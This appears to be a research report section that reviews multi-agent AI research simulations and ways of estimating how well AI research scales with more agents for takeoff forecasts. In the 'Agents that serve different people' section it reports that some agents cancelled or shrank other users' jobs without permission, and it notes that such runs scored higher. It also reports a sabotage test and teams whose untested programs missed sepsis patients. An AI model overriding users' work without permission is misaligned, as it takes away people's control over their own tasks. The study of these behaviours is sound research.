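*ResearchTown* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) represents a research community as a network of researchers and papers. Agents read, write and review by passing text along the network's links, so a new paper draws on the researchers and papers connected to it. *ResearchTown* tests whether the simulator can reconstruct papers that real researchers wrote.

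Using a real paper gives the test a fixed target, which is better than having a model rate how good a proposal sounds. But the test rewards resemblance to the paper, so the agents would lose marks for having a better idea than the original researchers. They would also gain marks for guessing the contents of a successful paper without having obtained its results, and they may have seen the paper in training.

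ResearchTown therefore partly passes the first check because it has an outside standard, but recognition is a serious concern under the second. It fails the third because its score measures resemblance rather than whether the research problem was solved. A stronger model or a longer run would normally help with the fourth, but here it might only produce closer imitations. The simulator is better suited to its other purpose, exploring which researchers and fields might combine their work.

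*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes a preprint server where separate laboratories of agents upload papers about their findings. A laboratory starting new work can search the server for papers close to its topic and build on them. A benchmark then measures how well the laboratories' methods perform.

This system passes the first check because a benchmark score doesn't depend on how impressive a paper sounds. It largely passes the second. The designers built the server and the search tool, so the sharing of papers can't be called emergent, but reading another laboratory's paper doesn't guarantee a better score. It is the only one of these communities that passes the third check, because a method can fail on the benchmark even if its paper reports a breakthrough.

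A paper on the server can still contain a wrong explanation of why a method works, and other laboratories may copy the explanation, much as Xu's agents filled their library with reviewers' remarks. Laboratories that keep working on the same benchmark may also fit their methods to its quirks. On the fourth check, AgentRxiv is from March 2025, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Its design is worth reusing with current models, especially to compare laboratories that can read each other's papers with laboratories that can't.

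### Review rules and the rate of discovery

An AI company with thousands of agents would face some of the administrative questions that these simulations address, such as which proposals get experiment compute, how many reviews each one needs and whether agents can resubmit rejected proposals. Science Utopia had three reviews per submission and about 2.8 submissions for each new paper, so each new paper required more than eight reviews on average. A company that let its agents resubmit freely could use a lot of its compute on reviewing.

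An AI company could also learn something about incentives and the spread of topics. In all ten matched comparisons by Jin and colleagues, populations with many cautious explorers ended with more active research directions than populations in which most researchers stayed with familiar work. The average difference was 8.5 directions. A company worried that its agents will all pursue the same idea might try rewarding small departures from earlier work. It would need to test this on its own agents, because the simulated result depends on budgets and careers, which an AI company may not have.

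These simulations can't show how fast a community makes discoveries, because the number of papers is a poor measure of that. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, and reports that AI systems produce research outputs faster than anyone can verify them. Doubling the number of such systems would double the number of papers, but a forecaster would also need to know how many of the papers contain a correct result that the others don't. AgentRxiv comes closest to providing that information, because its laboratories have to test their methods.

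## Group behaviours that may carry over to research teams

A simulation that can't give a speed may still reveal a mechanism. If copies of one model keep proposing the same ideas in a simulated seminar, they may do so in a laboratory too, even if the seminar produced nothing of value. But many behaviours come from the prompts, or from situations that a research team would never face. A mechanism is worth carrying over to a forecast if it meets three conditions:

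1. A research team shares the cause. Identical weights are a shared cause, while the personal budgets that drive researchers out of Science Utopia are not.
2. The behaviour appears in several models, preferably from different companies.
3. It reappears in tasks where a program or a test scores the outcome.

If a mechanism meets these conditions, we can infer the likely direction of its effect but not the size. The mechanism lowers the parallelization exponent λ if the share of output lost grows with every doubling of the team, and it lowers the ceiling on parallel work if extra agents eventually add nothing. A loss that takes the same share of output from teams of every size, such as a tenth of the agents' time spent on checking, changes neither λ nor the ceiling.

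### Copies that choose the same ideas

The team behind the leadership study also examined how much agent groups' research proposals vary. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected over 10,000 proposals on 20 topics, mostly from groups running on DeepSeek-V3. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. When five experts compared pairs of sets, the score matched their judgement 87% of the time.

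Proposals from groups of three and groups of seven were about equally diverse, with total Vendi scores of about 3.1 and 3.3 when the score per agent is multiplied by the number of agents. The score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47 mainly because each discussion ends in one proposal however many agents take part, and the score compares proposals from separate discussions. It would have fallen to 0.44 even if group size had made no difference. Ueda and colleagues found that larger groups produced more varied ideas, so simulated discussions don't settle the effect of group size.

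How a group worked made a larger difference. Groups of junior researchers scored 8.08 for variety and groups of experts from different fields scored 4.65, although a model that judged quality slightly preferred the experts' proposals. Without the hierarchy, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so seniority alone wasn't the cause. Initial variety was highest when agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, and splitting the group into subgroups kept criticism going for longer. These remedies ranked the same way on GPT-5.1, but its proposals stayed within a narrow range under every arrangement.

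The same crowding appears in research whose results are scored. Wen and colleagues had two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. In one team, each agent was assigned a different starting direction. In the other, the agents chose their own and soon crowded into a few approaches, such as self-training. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. The evidence of crowding depends on how Claude categorized the ideas, but a separate program calculated the scores. Because there was only one team of each kind, luck may explain some of the difference.

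Two other works link variety to performance. *FML-bench* (2025) compares agent designs on machine-learning research tasks and reports that designs that explored more widely tended to do better when they used the same model. The link was weaker across different models using the same design. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that the variety of an agent's ideas predicts its performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning contests. These are correlations, and a good agent may explore more widely because it finishes each experiment sooner.

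Copying narrows the search further. In one run by Wang and colleagues, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying speeds up a small team, but in a large team the same rate of copying puts many agents on one approach.

A simple calculation shows how crowding affects the returns to extra agents. Suppose a model considers ten ideas equally attractive, and each copy picks one at random:

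| Agents | Different ideas tried, on average | Different ideas tried if a program assigns them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |

Assigning directions helps a small team a lot. But if the model can only come up with ten ideas, assigning directions can't get a team of 100 to try an eleventh, so the other 90 agents can only refine the first ten. Convergence therefore lowers λ, and a model with few ideas also limits how many a team can try, whatever its size. Convergence meets all three conditions, although the scored evidence with assigned directions comes from a single comparison.

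### Compromise with the best-informed member

A group that discusses a question may settle on an answer worse than its best member's. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four agents talk for four rounds and then vote. One exercise, taken from research on human teams, asked the agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness to astronauts stranded on the Moon. One agent had NASA's assessment of every item. The team's ranking contained 79% more error than that agent's own. The figure was 82% when the researchers told the team who the expert was, so the extra error was not caused by failure to identify the expert.

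The transcripts suggest that teams fell behind their expert partly because they compromised. An agent without the information would suggest moving an item halfway towards the expert's position, and the others would agree. Teams that did this more often performed worse, though the link was not statistically significant in one of the three exercises. Teams of eight also fell further behind their expert than teams of two. All of these agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku or GPT-4o-mini, both small, old models.

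Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed teams that included stronger models, with 100 questions from each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best single member | Team | Team told who is best on each question | At least one member is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
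| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

The paper reports losses of up to 41.1% compared with an imaginary team that always picks a correct member when it has one. The largest loss was on Humanity's Last Exam, where the real team scored 28% and the imaginary one 47.5%. The gap between the team and its best single member was at most two points on four of the benchmarks, which could easily be chance, and only the 10.5-point loss on MATH-500 is large. When given a hint about who was best, teams beat their best single member on four benchmarks. A company could rarely supply that hint, because the researchers worked it out from how well the models did on each question.

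Copies of one model have the same ability but different information, since the agent that ran an experiment knows most about it. The Moon exercise therefore resembles a research meeting more closely than the mixed teams do. But agents have no reason to compromise when they can see a score. In the tile-packing runs, for example, they compared methods by how full the rectangle was. Compromise should therefore do most harm where no program can score the options, such as when a team chooses its next problem. There it lowers λ, because the best-informed member has less influence in a larger group. A team could avoid the loss by letting that member decide or by testing both options, though testing both would take more experiment compute.

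The same habit also helps protect a team from sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result was only slightly worse. A company that trained its agents to defer more readily might lose some of this protection.

### Work that nobody owns

Agents can each do their own part properly while nobody checks the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) calls this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help. In the paper's main task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. No program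 can do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% already brings the average cost to $1,445.

The study compared programs written by a single agent with programs written by teams, in which a manager divided the work into eight modules for eight coders who couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The teams' programs also cost less, because missing patients saves money, so the gap partly reflects a different balance between catching cases and saving money.

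The transcripts suggest that teams often reached this balance without noticing. Mythos Preview teams ran the finished program on real data, noticed the harm, and tried to fix it after noticing it less often than single agents did. Srinivasan and colleagues tested how much of this difference the three behaviours explain. The table shows the gain in cases caught relative to the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

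| Arrangement | Gain | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and the manager made it responsible for the whole system and allowed it to change any file. Neither telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible nor having agents review each other's modules closed the gap. The manager's document of safety requirements hardly changed how often anyone tested the program, though it probably made the agents more cautious in their own modules.

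Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the testing, noticing and fixing in the transcripts, and it had access to each run's final result while doing so. This could have made the explanation look stronger than it is, even though the model had to support each label with a quotation. The effect was also less clear in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points on this task, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. The lead and the document together closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, but testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of it for only one model.

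The same cause is present whenever a research team divides a project. If one agent prepares the data, another trains the model and a third writes the evaluation, none of them may check whether test questions have leaked into the training data. The AI Village's agents may have had the same problem when they recruited 39 people for an experiment without assigning any of them to an experimental condition. The outcomes in the sepsis task are counted, but all five models come from Anthropic, so the second condition is only partly met.

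Without a lead, this fault probably lowers λ, since a larger team divides its work into more parts and leaves more gaps between them. With one lead among eight coders, the loss becomes roughly fixed. In a team of hundreds, one lead might not be able to test everything and would then become one of the limits on the team. The study included no teams of that size.

The safety lead's success doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that managers made teams worse. Unlike those managers, the safety lead was responsible for the result but didn't control who learned what.

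### Agents that serve different people

In the sepsis task, all the agents had one employer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each act for a different person and share a limited resource. One of its four settings resembles a laboratory. In it, 4 to 16 researchers each give an agent a queue of jobs, all drawing on one overnight token budget. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. Each researcher explains the deadlines and consequences of only their own jobs. A program scores the value of the finished work as a percentage of what the best possible plan would achieve.

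| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everyone | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per researcher, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per researcher, no messages | 7% | 2% |

Agents in larger teams were often passive. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents took at least one action. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. The average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet and rose only from 3.3 to 4 for GPT. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not fully explain the difference. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished, which Paliskara and colleagues link especially to their lower scores.

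GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher. A company might therefore get better results from agents that its researchers would find intolerable to work with.

Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the Claude teams at every size. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people beat the single agent that served everyone, but the largest teams did not. In a related setting where four agents tried to merge code before a deadline, Opus 5 agents that knew the official priority order did about as well without a lead as with one.

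Agents within one laboratory may avoid most of this problem, because the laboratory can give them all the same ranking of experiments. The problem would return if departments competed for the same processors and each had agents loyal to its own project. Even with a shared ranking, a single agent could read requests from 16 people but probably not from 10,000. The evidence meets the second and third conditions well, because it covers models from several companies and uses scores calculated from logs. Whether it carries over therefore depends on the first condition.

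If this behaviour carries over to research teams, it mainly wastes experiment compute, because extra agents that start jobs they can't finish leave less compute for useful jobs. A forecaster who already allows for scarce experiments should not count this loss again in λ.

Another fault from the same study could affect even agents that share an employer. When agents ordered food or booked trips together, the agent that placed the final order often did so before reading a colleague's request. The colleague had sent the request in at least 94% of these runs, but the request was in the ordering agent's context in only 47% to 67%. In a lab, an agent might start an expensive training run before reading a colleague's warning. When failed orders were rerun with Opus 5, blocking each order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of them. Simply retrying fixed 46%, and letting only a lead place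 the order fixed 47%, so having a lead made almost no difference.

### Mechanisms that fade as the population grows

Some things that hold a small group together stop working in a large one even though each agent behaves as before. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to predict this before anyone pays for the large run. Both also worked on the critique that found an "average persona" in simulated populations. Their method splits the effect of a mechanism in two:

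effect = how often it reaches a decision × how much it changes the decision

A mechanism with several routes has one such product for each route, plus a term for interactions between routes. The first factor in each product depends on the simulation's structure, and researchers can often calculate it from the simulator's code. The second depends on the language model, so they have to measure it by showing an agent the information and recording its choice. If they can't establish every route, its strength and the important interactions, the method gives no prediction for the mechanism as a whole.

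Gossip is the clearest example. In a society of simple programs, any program that was treated badly told four others chosen at random. With 10 members, relevant gossip was available for 75% of decisions. With 1,000 members, it was available for only 1.3%, and its effect almost disappeared. A public record kept relevant information available for about 93% of decisions at every size. The programs responded to gossip in the same way at every size, so its effect faded only because it reached fewer decisions.

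Wu and Xiao also found that the population size at which gossip fails is proportional to the number of recipients multiplied by how long a message remains available. Doubling the recipients while halving that time therefore leaves the size unchanged. An earlier test of this rule failed, probably because each program remembered only 20 reports and new ones replaced the old. The successful test removed that limit.

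In one experiment, a language-model agent was told about its partner and asked whether it would share money. A single report that the partner had kept money before stopped the main model from giving, while the same report about someone else had no detectable effect. Five of six models became less willing to share after the report about their partner. When Wu and Xiao put such agents into a society with one selfish member, gossip led to ten punishments among 8 agents but reached none of the 945 decisions among 64 agents.

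The wording of a report also affected how agents behaved. When agents were told only how many others had complained about a partner, they showed no sign of considering the size of the population. Once the report included a percentage, population size affected their choices in both model families tested. A laboratory's agents might therefore behave differently if they are shown the failure rate as well as "five failed replications".

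The method predicts directions better than exact numbers. For one published model, it predicted the collapse at a population 2 to 2.5 times too small. A prediction that one language model would ignore population size failed completely. The share of agents that gave money without any information rose from about 0.6 to 0.93 within days, even though the model name stayed the same.

For a research team, the equivalent of gossip is a warning that a method doesn't work. If an agent sends it to four colleagues, it may prevent most repeated mistakes in a team of eight and almost none in a team of a thousand. A shared log removes that limit but creates another, because each agent can read only so much. Wu and Xiao suggest a formula for how long a message survives in a full memory:

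effective lifetime = 1 ÷ (1/normal lifetime + new messages per hour/memory size)

Suppose a warning would stay useful for 12 hours, each agent can see the latest 100 messages, and every agent writes two messages an hour. The warning then lasts about three and a half hours in a team of ten and about half an hour in a team of 100. Better search or summaries would make it last longer. The formula is a plausible explanation of the failed test, but it still needs to be tested.

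The same cause is present in any team with limited messages or limited reading, and the basic response appears in several models, but there is no evidence yet from a research task with a score. The effect probably limits how much work a team can usefully do in parallel, and a good public record would raise that limit. An exponent measured in a team of eight could also be too high for a team of a thousand, if some of the small team's efficiency came from messages that the larger one would miss.

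### Current defaults or lasting limits

Companies that depend on agent teams will try to remove these faults. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts and that this is unlikely to last. If so, today's measurements come from agents that nobody has trained for teamwork, and a forecast that treated the faults as permanent would be too pessimistic.

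The remedies in these studies strongly support this objection, because many took only a few lines of instructions. In another setting from Paliskara and colleagues, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. Three instructions raised Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent serving everyone without those instructions. Training can also help with variety. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model's coverage of different kinds of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943 on a scale up to 1, but its coverage of different kinds of contribution rose only from 0.370 to 0.425.

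But a company can only train away the faults it notices. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task and the smallest on the recommender, so a good result on the recommender wouldn't have revealed the problem on the sepsis task. Remedies don't transfer reliably either. Having a lead helped with shared budgets but not with food orders. A company will probably find such faults quickly if a program scores the team's output, but if nothing scores it, agents could compromise on poor research directions for a long time.

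Training also can't remove every cause. It can teach an agent to defer to a colleague who knows more or to test the whole system, but the agent will still be able to read only so much of a log, and copies will still share one stock of ideas, even if training enlarges it. Better tools can raise those limits, but a team that keeps growing may reach them again.

Human groups have most of these faults too. They settle too early on one idea, assume that somebody else has checked, and compete for budgets. A value of λ based on human research already includes those losses, so a forecaster should lower it further only if agents suffer more from them. Pappu and colleagues give one example where agents may. They cite studies in which human teams performed as well as their expert once they knew who it was, but their own agent teams did not. Because those agents ran on small models and the human results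 came from earlier experiments, the comparison justifies only a small reduction.

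## Turning a measured result into a takeoff parameter

The AIRA2 experiments on Kaggle contests look like the best available source for a value of λ, but the value calculated from their results can't be right. The models were strong, the runs lasted three days, and a separate program scored the results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues varied the number of workers from one to eight and fitted a formula that links the number of workers and the running time to the score. Calculating λ from that formula takes a few lines of arithmetic.

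### From scores to a speed-up

The fitted formula is:

P = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = a × log(c × t + 1) × log(b × N + 1)

Here P is the average percentile among the human entries, N is the number of workers and t is the running time in hours. The constants are a = 0.973, b = 4.854 and c = 2.631, and the formula reproduces the published scores when the logarithms are base 10. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the constants α, β and γ, but their β is unrelated to the β in the growth equation. They fitted the constants to runs of up to 72 hours with one, two, four and eight workers, and the formula explains 98% of the variation in the average scores.

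To get λ from this, we can estimate how long one worker would need to reach the score that eight workers reach in three hours. The single worker and the group would then have solved equally hard problems, so if the growth equation holds, the single worker's time divided by three hours is 8^λ.

For eight workers after three hours, g is 0.973 × 0.949 × 1.600, or 1.48, which gives a score of 59.6, compared with the measured 59.9. One worker reaches the same g after about 36 hours. Eight workers are therefore 12 times as fast as one, and λ = log 12 ÷ log 8, or about 1.2.

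A λ of 1.2 would mean that a hundred researchers get 250 times as much done as one. That is implausible, because one worker could take turns on eight lines of work and finish in about 24 hours what eight workers do in three hours. A lone worker that needs 36 hours is searching inefficiently. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a single worker tends to get stuck on a mediocre solution, while several workers produce more varied ones.

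The answer also changes with the time at which we make the comparison:

| Running time of eight workers | Time one worker would need | Speed-up | Apparent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 hours | 3.6 times | 0.6 |
| 1 hour | 5.2 hours | 5 times | 0.8 |
| 3 hours | 36 hours | 12 times | 1.2 |
| 8 hours | 10 days | 30 times | 1.6 |
| 24 hours | 93 days | 93 times | 2.2 |

The last two rows are far outside the fitted range, which ends at 72 hours. But the first three rows alone span most of the values that forecasters argue about. Someone could confirm Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 just by choosing to stop the measurement after half an hour.

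Noise also makes λ uncertain. The standard error of the eight workers' score at three hours is 3.6 points. Changing the score by that much in either direction gives a range of 20 to 81 hours for a single worker to match it, and a range of 0.9 to 1.6 for λ. These ranges somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because part of the standard error comes from differences between contests, and every version of the system entered the same 30 contests.

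### A fixed task runs out of improvements

The apparent λ rises with time because the score levels off. By the formula, one worker takes about four hours to get from the 57th percentile to the 58th, but about 875 hours to get from the 73rd to the 74th. Once both teams are on the flat part of the curve, a small difference in score corresponds to a very large difference in time.

The formula also hides how uneven the gains were. Instead of using it, we can take the measured scores and interpolate between them on a logarithmic time scale:

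| Comparison | Time the smaller team needs | Speed-up | Apparent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 workers against 1, after 3 hours | 24 hours | 8 times | 1.5 |
| 8 workers against 4, after 3 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.5 times | 0.6 |
| 8 workers against 4, after 24 hours | 27 hours | 1.1 times | 0.2 |
| 8 workers against 4, after 72 hours | Less than 72 hours | Less than 1 | Below 0 |

After 24 hours, four workers scored 71.2 and eight scored 71.8. After 72 hours, four scored 76.5 and eight scored 76.0. The formula predicts a lead of about four points for the eight workers at both times. These gaps are all within the noise, so they don't prove that the last four workers were useless. But a forecaster who compared only four and eight workers at 24 hours would conclude that λ is close to zero, while the formula gives a λ above 1 for the same comparison.

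After 24 hours, eight workers were above the 99th percentile in 6 of the 30 contests, so extra workers could hardly improve those scores. In five others, the eight workers stayed below the 40th percentile and gained less than two points between the third hour and the 72nd. The average therefore depends mostly on the remaining 19 contests.

In Wang and colleagues' results on Graph Node Classification, two communicating agents beat a single agent because they had a second try at a task on which long runs add almost nothing. The single agent's average score rose from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve, while the communicating pair reached 57.4 in six hours. The better of two agents that never communicated scored 57.6. Yet comparing the pair with the single agent gives an apparent λ of about 3. At its recent pace, the single agent would need another 40 hours to catch up, which makes the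 pair look nearly nine times as fast.

### Workers that brought their own processors

Each AIRA2 worker had its own graphics processor (GPU), so eight workers also had eight times the experiment compute of one. With Davidson and Houlden's weights of 0.5 for labour and for experiments, multiplying both inputs by 8 multiplies research input by:

8^(0.5 × λ) × 8^0.5 = 8^(0.5 × λ + 0.5)

The experiment therefore measures 0.5 × λ + 0.5 rather than λ. If the true λ were 0.6, the measured exponent would be 0.8. AIRA2's exponent of 1.2 implies a λ of 1.4, which is even less believable than the uncorrected 1.2.

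Extra GPUs can greatly speed up research without extra agents. SkyPilot, whose software launches computing jobs, gave one Claude Code agent 16 GPUs and Karpathy's autoresearch task, in which the agent edits a program that trains a small language model for five minutes at a time. The agent submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours. SkyPilot estimates that the agent would have needed about 72 hours to reach the same result with one GPU. If 16 agents with one GPU each had achieved this ninefold speed-up, the usual calculation would have given a λ of 0.8, even though one agent was enough to achieve it.

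The estimate is based on a simulated single-GPU run, and the speed-up matches the ratio of experiments per hour, 90 to 10. It therefore leaves out any difference in how well the agent searched, though SkyPilot observed one. With 16 GPUs, the agent tested six model widths at once and saw the trend immediately, whereas an agent testing one at a time might have given up after the first disappointing result.

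Labour may limit little of the work in *Athanor*, a system that runs research on how to improve language models after their initial training. *Athanor* (2026) reports that over a 104-hour campaign, the agents spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs to finish and 3.6% reasoning about results. The campaign cost about $11,800, and the agents' own computing made up 9% of that. Doubling the number of agents on the same GPUs would probably have lengthened the queue without making the research much faster.

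The same confound appears with physical equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), agents improved the programs that control robots, and larger teams found a good program sooner. But each additional agent came with an additional robot, so the result can't show how much another agent would help in a laboratory with a fixed number of robots.

### Ranks, repeated tries and small teams

A Kaggle percentile measures the share of entries a solution beats, not how much better the solution is. Near the top of a crowded leaderboard, a tiny gain in accuracy can move a solution past hundreds of entries, while elsewhere a large gain may not change its rank. The growth equation takes the rate of software improvement as an input, and no fixed formula converts percentiles into that rate.

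Comparing the time to reach the same score avoids this problem within one contest, because relabelling the scores doesn't change when a team reaches them. But averaging the percentiles of 30 contests before making the comparison brings the problem back. Calculating a speed-up for each contest and then averaging the speed-ups would be better.

Much of the early gain also came from trying many solutions and keeping the best. After three hours, eight workers that shared with each other led a single worker by 18.6 points, and eight that shared nothing led by 13.4. By 72 hours, the lead without sharing had fallen to 1.7 points. A short experiment would mostly have measured the benefit of repeated tries, which soon shrinks, whereas the growth equation assumes that discoveries accumulate.

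Takeoff forecasts also involve thousands or millions of agents, and an experiment with eight workers can't test the formula's predictions at that scale. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a form in which the score approaches 100 as the number of workers grows, so the formula always predicts that more workers help and can't reveal a ceiling on parallel work. For a million workers, it predicts a score of 86 after three hours, the same score it predicts for one worker after 8,000 years.

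### The parameter that carried over to a newer model

One finding would be valuable to forecasters if it is general. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that b, the constant that governs the effect of extra workers, depends on how the system organizes its workers and not on the language model. They kept the value of b from Gemini 3.0 Pro, refitted the other two constants using runs with one and two Gemini 3.1 Pro workers, and predicted the scores of runs with eight workers. The typical error was 3.6 percentile points.

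If this held more widely, researchers could measure the effect of team size once, with hundreds of copies of a cheap model, and then run only one or two copies of each new frontier model to set the remaining constants. That would solve much of the cost problem described under the fourth check, and forecasters could give more weight to results from older models.

The test is not very sensitive to b, though. Doubling b and refitting the formula to the single worker's scores would change the prediction for eight workers at 24 hours by only about two points, less than the typical error. Both models also come from Google, and the researchers used the same system and contests for both.

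A constant b also doesn't imply a constant λ, because the apparent λ depends on c as well. The value of c fell from 2.631 to 0.481 because the newer model made most of its progress in the first few hours. With the new constants, eight workers running for three hours match one worker running for about 11 hours, and λ drops from 1.2 to 0.64. But the formula fits the newer model badly at that point, predicting a score of 62 when the measured score was 71.7. Using the measured score raises the single worker's time to about 34 hours and returns λ to 1.2. We therefore can't tell whether the value of parallel work changed between the two models, even though the formula fits the data as a whole quite well.

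Under the formula, the best way to use 24 GPU-hours also changes, from four workers for six hours with the older model to two workers for twelve hours with the newer one.

### Trammell's proposed experiment

Trammell suggests measuring the value of parallel work directly. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. They would look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way, then see how far better coordination tools move that point. The experiment would have to distinguish diminishing returns from working in parallel from those caused by ideas getting harder to find.

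In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set level of prediction error in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds, and that Bicker's AI agent then lowered it to 95.2 seconds. A team that started from the 45-minute program could find a 28-fold improvement, while an equally good team that started from the recent record might find only 2%.

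As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the whole experiment, but several have done parts of it:

| Study | What it varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Teams of up to 100 agents, with 12 hours per task | A fixed pool of experiment compute, and more than a few runs of large teams |
| AIRA2 | 1 to 8 workers over 72 hours | Separate budgets for labour and GPUs |
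| SkyPilot | GPUs for a single agent | More than one agent, and repeated runs |

Wang and colleagues came closest, but every agent had its own verifier, so larger teams had more experiment compute as well as more labour. On one task, writing fast code for GPUs, a single team of 100 agents needed 100 H100s to test its code and another 40 GPUs to run the agents.

*AutoScientists* (2026) offers a better comparison for this purpose because it kept the number of experiments roughly equal. It reports that three small teams of agents found seven improvements to a language-model training program in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100. One of the seven was only a remeasurement of the starting program, and the gap in final prediction error was about half a percent. Still, if repeated runs confirmed this result, it would suggest that a team can choose better experiments as well as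 run more of them.

Other studies supply useful methods. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs of a version of the speedrun with 18 models. Some runs lasted eight days, so long, repeated runs are feasible. The study varied the model but not the team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) varied team size from 1 to 32 agents building web applications, and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. But tokens per agent measure only resource use, and a team could lower the figure by adding agents that do nothing.

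### How to design it

A version that could set a number in a takeoff model would need these steps:

1. Choose population sizes that grow by a constant factor, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. Each fourfold step then gives its own estimate of λ, and a ceiling would appear as a step that adds nothing. A few runs in which the agents can't communicate would show how much of the gain comes from repeated tries.

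2. Fix the time and record the best result every hour. Suppose the comparison is at 72 hours. If λ is 0.6, a team needs 2.3 times as long to catch up with one four times its size, so running the smaller teams for a little over a week should show when they catch up. The researchers would then not have to extrapolate, as we did for AIRA2's single worker.

3. Give the agents and the experiments separate budgets. All five populations should share a pool of 8 GPUs, and then the researchers should repeat the runs with 32. At 95 seconds each, 8 GPUs can complete at most 38 full training runs an hour, so each of 256 agents would get one about every seven hours. The runs that score the agents' work must come out of the same pool.

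4. Start from several different records. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* already provides tasks based on 19 successive NanoGPT records, each of which starts with the previous record's program. The researchers would measure how long a team takes to improve each program by the same percentage.

5. Repeat every combination. Suppose the time to reach a given result varies by about 30% from run to run. Five repeats would then determine the average λ to within roughly 0.1, but the λ of a single fourfold step only to within about 0.3. Finding a ceiling would therefore take extra runs of the largest teams.

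6. Log what every agent tried and how long it waited. Without this, researchers would learn that λ is low but not why.

The separate budgets in step 3 make it possible to calculate λ. Suppose that quadrupling the agents on the same GPUs makes progress 1.5 times as fast, while quadrupling the GPUs for the same agents makes it twice as fast. The exponents are then 0.29 for agents and 0.5 for GPUs. Dividing the agents' exponent by a labour weight of 0.5 gives a λ of 0.58. If quadrupling both made progress more than three times as fast, the two inputs would depend on each other more than Davidson and Houlden's formula allows, and a shortage of experiments would slow progress more than the formula predicts.

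Starting the agents from several records separates λ from β. If 16 agents are five times as fast as one from every starting point, λ is again 0.58, however much longer the later improvements take. That extra time is evidence about β. METR (2026) also recommends the speedrun for comparing agents with people, because its public record shows how human progress accumulated. In a later post, METR proposes separating the costs of tokens, experiment compute and human labour, and estimates that another 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. Data like these could help establish whether λ differs between agents and humans.

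A drawback of the public record is that a model may have seen the later solutions in training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the same warning about Kaggle, where a longer search may simply raise the chance of recalling a published solution. The safest starting points are records set after the model's training data ended. Researchers could also change the data or the target enough that the old solutions no longer work.

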